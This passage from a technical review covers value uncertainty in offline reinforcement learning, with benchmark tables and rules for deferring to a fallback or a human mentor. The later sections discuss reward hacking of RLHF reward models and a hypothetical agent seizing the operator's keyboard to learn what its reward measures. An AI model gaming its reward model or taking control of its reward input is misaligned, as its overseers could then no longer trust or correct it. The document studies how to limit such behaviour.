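The gradient lowers each action's value in proportion to $p(a) - d(a)$, where $d(a)$ is the action's share of the data in that state and $p(a) = e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$ is close to 1 for an action whose estimated value is much higher than the rest.

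CQL can succeed where an uncertainty penalty fails. Suppose the record contains only an action worth 5, and every network in an ensemble estimates the value of an unfamiliar action at 8. Because the networks agree, an uncertainty penalty would be zero and the agent would take the unfamiliar action. CQL pushes that action's value down with a force of $0.95\eta$, because the action is unfamiliar and looks better than the recorded one. Once the value has fallen to 3, the force is only $0.12\eta$. CQL thus acts most strongly on the overestimates that would mislead the agent, and it doesn't rely on networks disagreeing where data are missing. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found in regression tests that ensembles often don't disagree there.

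The drawback is that CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the record, not on how many times the action was tried. Suppose two actions both have an estimated reward of 1, one makes up 99% of the record and the other 1%, and $\eta = 0.01$. If the ordinary loss is half the squared error, CQL lowers the rarer action's value by about 0.39, whether that 1% represents 1,000 trials or one. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a penalty of two standard deviations of the estimate would be about 0.06 after 1,000 trials and 2 after one. The paper that introduced SAC-N and EDAC also measured how far each agent's chosen actions were from the recorded ones, and concluded that penalising actions according to confidence is better than penalising all unfamiliar ones.

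### The comparison in 2026

Nine of the D4RL data sets appear both in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and in that of Luis and colleagues. They cover three simulated robots, and a score of 100 corresponds to an expert:

| Method | How it limits unfamiliar actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UWAC | Uncertainty estimate | 48.6 |
| Imitation | Copies recorded actions | 51.9 |
| IQL | Learns values from recorded actions only | 76.9 |
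| CQL | Lowers unfamiliar actions | 77.6 |
| RAMBO | Pessimistic environment model | 83.5 |
| PBRL | Ensemble uncertainty | 84.4 |
| QU-SAC | Estimated variance of Q-values | 84.4 |
| MCQ | Milder form of CQL's approach | 88.6 |
| EDAC | Lowest value in a diverse ensemble | 93.5 |
| QDQ | Spread of recorded returns | 94.2 |
| CBOP | Inferred uncertainty about Q-values | 96.7 |

(The averages come from the individual scores, because the totals that Zhang and colleagues print for CQL and IQL don't match their rows.)

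The three best methods all estimate some kind of uncertainty, but so does the worst, which scored below imitation. Most of the scores come from the methods' original publications, so the methods also differ in tuning and other details. QDQ's high score doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty helps, since its uncertainty measure includes randomness in the returns.

On six maze tasks for a four-legged robot, QDQ averaged 66.7, IQL 63.0 and CQL 50.6. IQL was ahead on both data sets for the largest maze, averaging 43.6 to QDQ's 33.4. Zhang and colleagues left out EDAC, PBRL, UWAC and MCQ because the papers on those methods gave no usable settings for these tasks.

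Chenreddy and Delage compared the methods more directly in 2026, using fixed data from five Atari games and the same image-processing network for every method. Averaged over the games, the single-network version of ERSAC scored 64.0, CQL and IQL both scored 63.8, and SAC-N scored 52.2. The paper calls these scores average returns, but a game of Pong can't score above 21, so they are presumably rescaled. ERSAC was best in Seaquest and Hero, CQL in Breakout and Pong, and IQL in Q\*bert. Each result is an average over three seeds, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 for the three leading methods, so their overall scores are effectively tied. ERSAC's better treatment of uncertainty clearly improved on SAC-N, but it did no better than CQL and IQL, which don't estimate uncertainty.

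## Using value uncertainty to decide when to defer or stop

A deployed agent can use uncertainty in its Q-values to decide whether to act. Suppose it has a fallback of known value, such as stopping or handing control to a person. It computes a lower bound on the value of its preferred action and acts only if that bound exceeds the fallback's value. Otherwise it takes the fallback or asks for help.

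Suppose actions A, B and C are the agent's best options in three different situations, and the fallback is always worth 0.5. All three have an estimated value of 1, and the lower bound is two standard deviations below the estimate. The last two columns show what happens if the agent's standard deviations are ten times too small:

| Action | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Decision | Lower bound, spread understated | Decision |
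|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | act | 1 | act |
| B | 0.03 | 0.94 | act | 0.99 | act |
| C | 1 | −1 | defer | 0.8 | act |

The error reverses only the decision about C. Under the correct belief, there is a 31% chance that C is worth less than the fallback, but the overconfident agent puts that chance below one in a million. Errors of this size are possible because, for a state that leads back to itself, the recursions with fresh noise understate the standard deviation by a factor of about 14 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

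Deferring loses 0.5 on average, because C is worth 1 on average and the fallback only 0.5. Asking a person can be better than either option. If the person could tell the agent C's exact value, the agent would take C when that value is above 0.5 and fall back otherwise, which is worth about 1.2 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the agent's return by less than 0.2. The overconfident agent would expect to gain almost nothing from the answer, so it wouldn't ask.

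### Handing over control in simulated traffic

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, tested a similar rule on a simulated truck that had to cross a busy intersection with a partly blocked view. Every second the agent chose to stop, keep its speed or go. The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. An ensemble of ten networks with randomised prior functions estimated the Q-values, and a backup policy took over when the variance across their estimates exceeded a threshold. The backup stopped the truck before the intersection if there was still room to brake. Otherwise it followed the agent's choice, because braking too late could have left the truck in the path of other cars.

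In training, the other cars drove at up to 15 metres per second. The researchers then raised this limit in steps to 25, and started the truck where it had a clear view so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without the backup, collisions rose sharply with speed. With the backup and a strict threshold, collisions fell to almost zero, but the truck more often failed to cross in time.

The rule also helped in ordinary traffic. One version of the agent learned a whole return distribution in each network, so it could hand over because of either chance or missing knowledge. These are averages over five trained agents, each tested on the same 1,000 episodes:

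| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble of return distributions, no backup | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Backup when returns vary too much | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Backup when returns vary or networks disagree too much | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Backup under a stricter limit on returns alone | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

The limit on disagreement removed the last collisions and added 1.7 seconds, much less than the stricter limit on returns added. But a test of this size would probably show no collisions even if the crash rate were one in 10,000 crossings, which would be far too high for a real road. Hoel and colleagues expect that a real vehicle would need a separate safety layer.

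A rule that blocks any action whose Q-value has a standard deviation above a fixed limit ignores the action's estimated value. With a limit of 1, it would block an action with an estimated value of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, even though that action is almost certainly better than a fallback worth 0. The right limit also depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would require a limit ten times as high.

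The quality of the warning signal was also hard to judge from ordinary traffic. The number of networks and the size of their prior functions made little difference there, but when either was too small, the agent failed to recognise many dangerous situations involving faster cars.

### When a question is worth asking

High uncertainty is not always a reason to ask. Suppose two actions are worth 7 and 6 in one case and 3 and 2 in another, and the agent doesn't know which case it is in. The first action is better in both cases, so the answer can't change the decision.

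In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) trained an agent on simple grid tasks and let it ask a language model what to do next. The agent asked only if the predicted gain from the answer, minus a margin for error, was at least the cost of asking. In one task, over 20 seeds, this rule raised the average return by about 0.03 compared with never asking. The agent asked 75 to 82 questions, depending on the language model, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always asked. In a second task, the rule made no measurable difference.

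Asking for advice based on epistemic uncertainty alone did worse than never asking. The uncertainty was above the threshold in almost every state, so the agent asked nearly all the time, and the advice was often worse than what the agent had already learned.

The margin for error was meant to cover the true error 90% of the time. It covered 47% of the relevant cases at first, and 85% after the researchers calibrated it separately for each group of cases. A margin with a formal guarantee was larger than any possible gain, so an agent using it never asked. Even the successful rule did no better than asking the same number of questions early on, so its benefit seems to have come from asking rarely rather than from recognising when to ask.

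Other recent systems decide when to hand over without estimating Q-values. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over that step if the proposal's uncertainty score is too high. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds small networks to a trained robot policy. These networks use the policy's internal representation of a situation to estimate how well the training demonstrations covered that situation. Both approaches avoid the computation a value ensemble requires, but neither score measures how much reward is at stake.

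### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove what an idealised agent could achieve by deferring. The agent keeps a posterior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. It collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

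For example, suppose four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. A bold policy is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 in these models, and a careful one is worth 0.5 in all four. With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the bold policy. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers the third, where the bold policy is worth nothing, and chooses the careful one.

An agent that plans for the worst case rarely tries anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. At each step it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and computes how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

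Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event $E$. The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine a world-model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives no reward ever again.
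2. Before $E$ has happened, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so no data can change the ratio of their probabilities.
3. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to $1/c$ of its initial value is at most $1/c$. The imagined model therefore also tends to keep some probability.
4. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent's worst case includes the imagined model, in which causing $E$ is worth 0. The agent chooses something else, or defers if every option is worth 0.

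If $w_E$ is the initial probability of the imagined model, the agent causes $E$ for the first time with probability at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The designers don't have to describe $E$ to the agent, which helps when nobody can list every possible disaster. But they need some idea of $w_E$ to choose $\beta$. If $w_E$ is one in 100,000, a $\beta$ of 0.95 gives a bound of 5,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999.

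The results depend on several assumptions:

- The true world and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's hypotheses.
- The event is simple enough for a world-model in the agent's set to recognise it.
- The actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount.
- The agent has enough computing power to compare all its models, which is unrealistic for any rich set of them.

The performance results also don't include a rate, so the agent might need the mentor for a very long time. The safety result doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes.

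The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid the first accident of some kind would also avoid the first success of an equally simple kind, unless the mentor took the decisive action. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

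### How a lower bound can mislead

Even a precise Q-value estimate reflects only the reward the designer specified. In a version of the driving test with little traffic, the agent that maximised average reward drove through at full speed unless it saw a car, and it crashed in about 11% of episodes. More training would not have helped, because this policy was optimal for a reward that penalised a crash no more than it rewarded a crossing. The ensemble could have agreed perfectly on the policy's value. Training the agent to maximise the average of its worst half of outcomes cut collisions to 0.1% and raised the crossing time from 15.8 to 24 seconds. This worked because the reward included collisions. If a reward omits some harm, neither disagreement within the ensemble nor the spread of predicted returns will reveal it.

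An agent can be uncertain about what its reward measures. Cohen and Hutter consider an operator who types in the reward. The reward might be whatever number someone types, or it might be the operator's satisfaction. Both hypotheses fit the data as long as the operator types honestly. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent would not, because seizing the keyboard has a low value under the satisfaction hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it. The argument also requires the agent to have thought of the satisfaction hypothesis.

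Learned uncertainty estimates in general have the same problem. In regression tests by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, ensemble members made similar wrong predictions between clusters of data, and a lower bound computed from such an ensemble would allow the agent to act there.

Rare errors in uncertainty estimates matter much more when an agent searches for good actions. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions that are all really worth 0, with a fallback worth 0.5. Its value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, but it reports a standard deviation of 0.1 for ten of the actions and the correct value for the rest. The agent takes an action only if its lower bound, set three reported standard deviations below the estimate, exceeds the fallback's value. An action picked at random meets this condition only 0.2% of the time, but the chance that at least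 one of the 1,000 does is about 93%, and an agent that picks the highest lower bound will find it. About 90% of the actions that qualify are ones whose uncertainty the agent understated. Testing the uncertainty estimates on randomly chosen actions would therefore reveal little about how safe the agent's own choices are.

Making the rule stricter also has drawbacks, as the truck's longer waits show. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which always assuming the worst hurt agents' performance more than it helped. Caution can also preserve the uncertainty that caused it. Chenreddy and Delage describe a cautious operator who always replaces machines early, so even a large record contains little about how old machines perform. Likewise, an agent that always falls back in some situation learns about the fallback but not about the action it avoided.

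### Reward and value models for language models

Little work exists on epistemic uncertainty in the Q-values of language-model agents, and none of the studies below uses it to decide when a deployed agent should stop or ask. Most related work concerns reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. If a whole answer counts as one action, the Q-value is the expected reward, as in the three-action example. The language model may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking.

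A pessimistic reward can limit this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the formula

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation covers the plausible rewards for an answer. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it −1. The pessimistic reward is close to the average of 0.6 when $\beta$ is very large, 0.18 when $\beta = 1$ and −0.84 when $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the minimum of −1. Two common rules for ensembles, the average and the minimum, are therefore extreme cases of one formula.

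A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, and is exact for a normal distribution if the penalty is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, it would give −2.96, far below the score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they stress that the formula needs calibrated uncertainty. The formula also can't correct an error that all the reward models share, such as overrating long answers.

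*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, random dropout of network units, and Bayesian regression on the last layer. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and the gains from larger models levelled off, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The upper and lower bounds on people's preferences had average errors below 1 percentage point. But this measure counts only bounds that fall on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so a useless interval from 0 to 100% would get a perfect score. The comparison also left out training a language model against the reward models, a process in which unusual answers become common.

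Two other proposals do build uncertainty into that training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to attach an uncertainty estimate to each score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards when members of a value ensemble disagree or when human annotators do, which is closer to using Q-value uncertainty. With 10% to 30% annotation noise, this method kept safety violations near zero, while violations rose steadily for the comparison methods.

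Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use value uncertainty to encourage exploration rather than to decide when to defer or stop. They add several value heads to a language model. These are small output networks that predict the final reward from a partly written answer, each trained on a different resampled part of the data. The model receives an exploration bonus when the heads disagree, and also when it writes text to which it assigns low probability. The method improved scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by about 3 points. Dai and colleagues also found that during ordinary training, the model's confidence in its answers became less and less related to whether they were correct. A deferral rule based on that confidence could therefore get worse during training, even while the answers improve.
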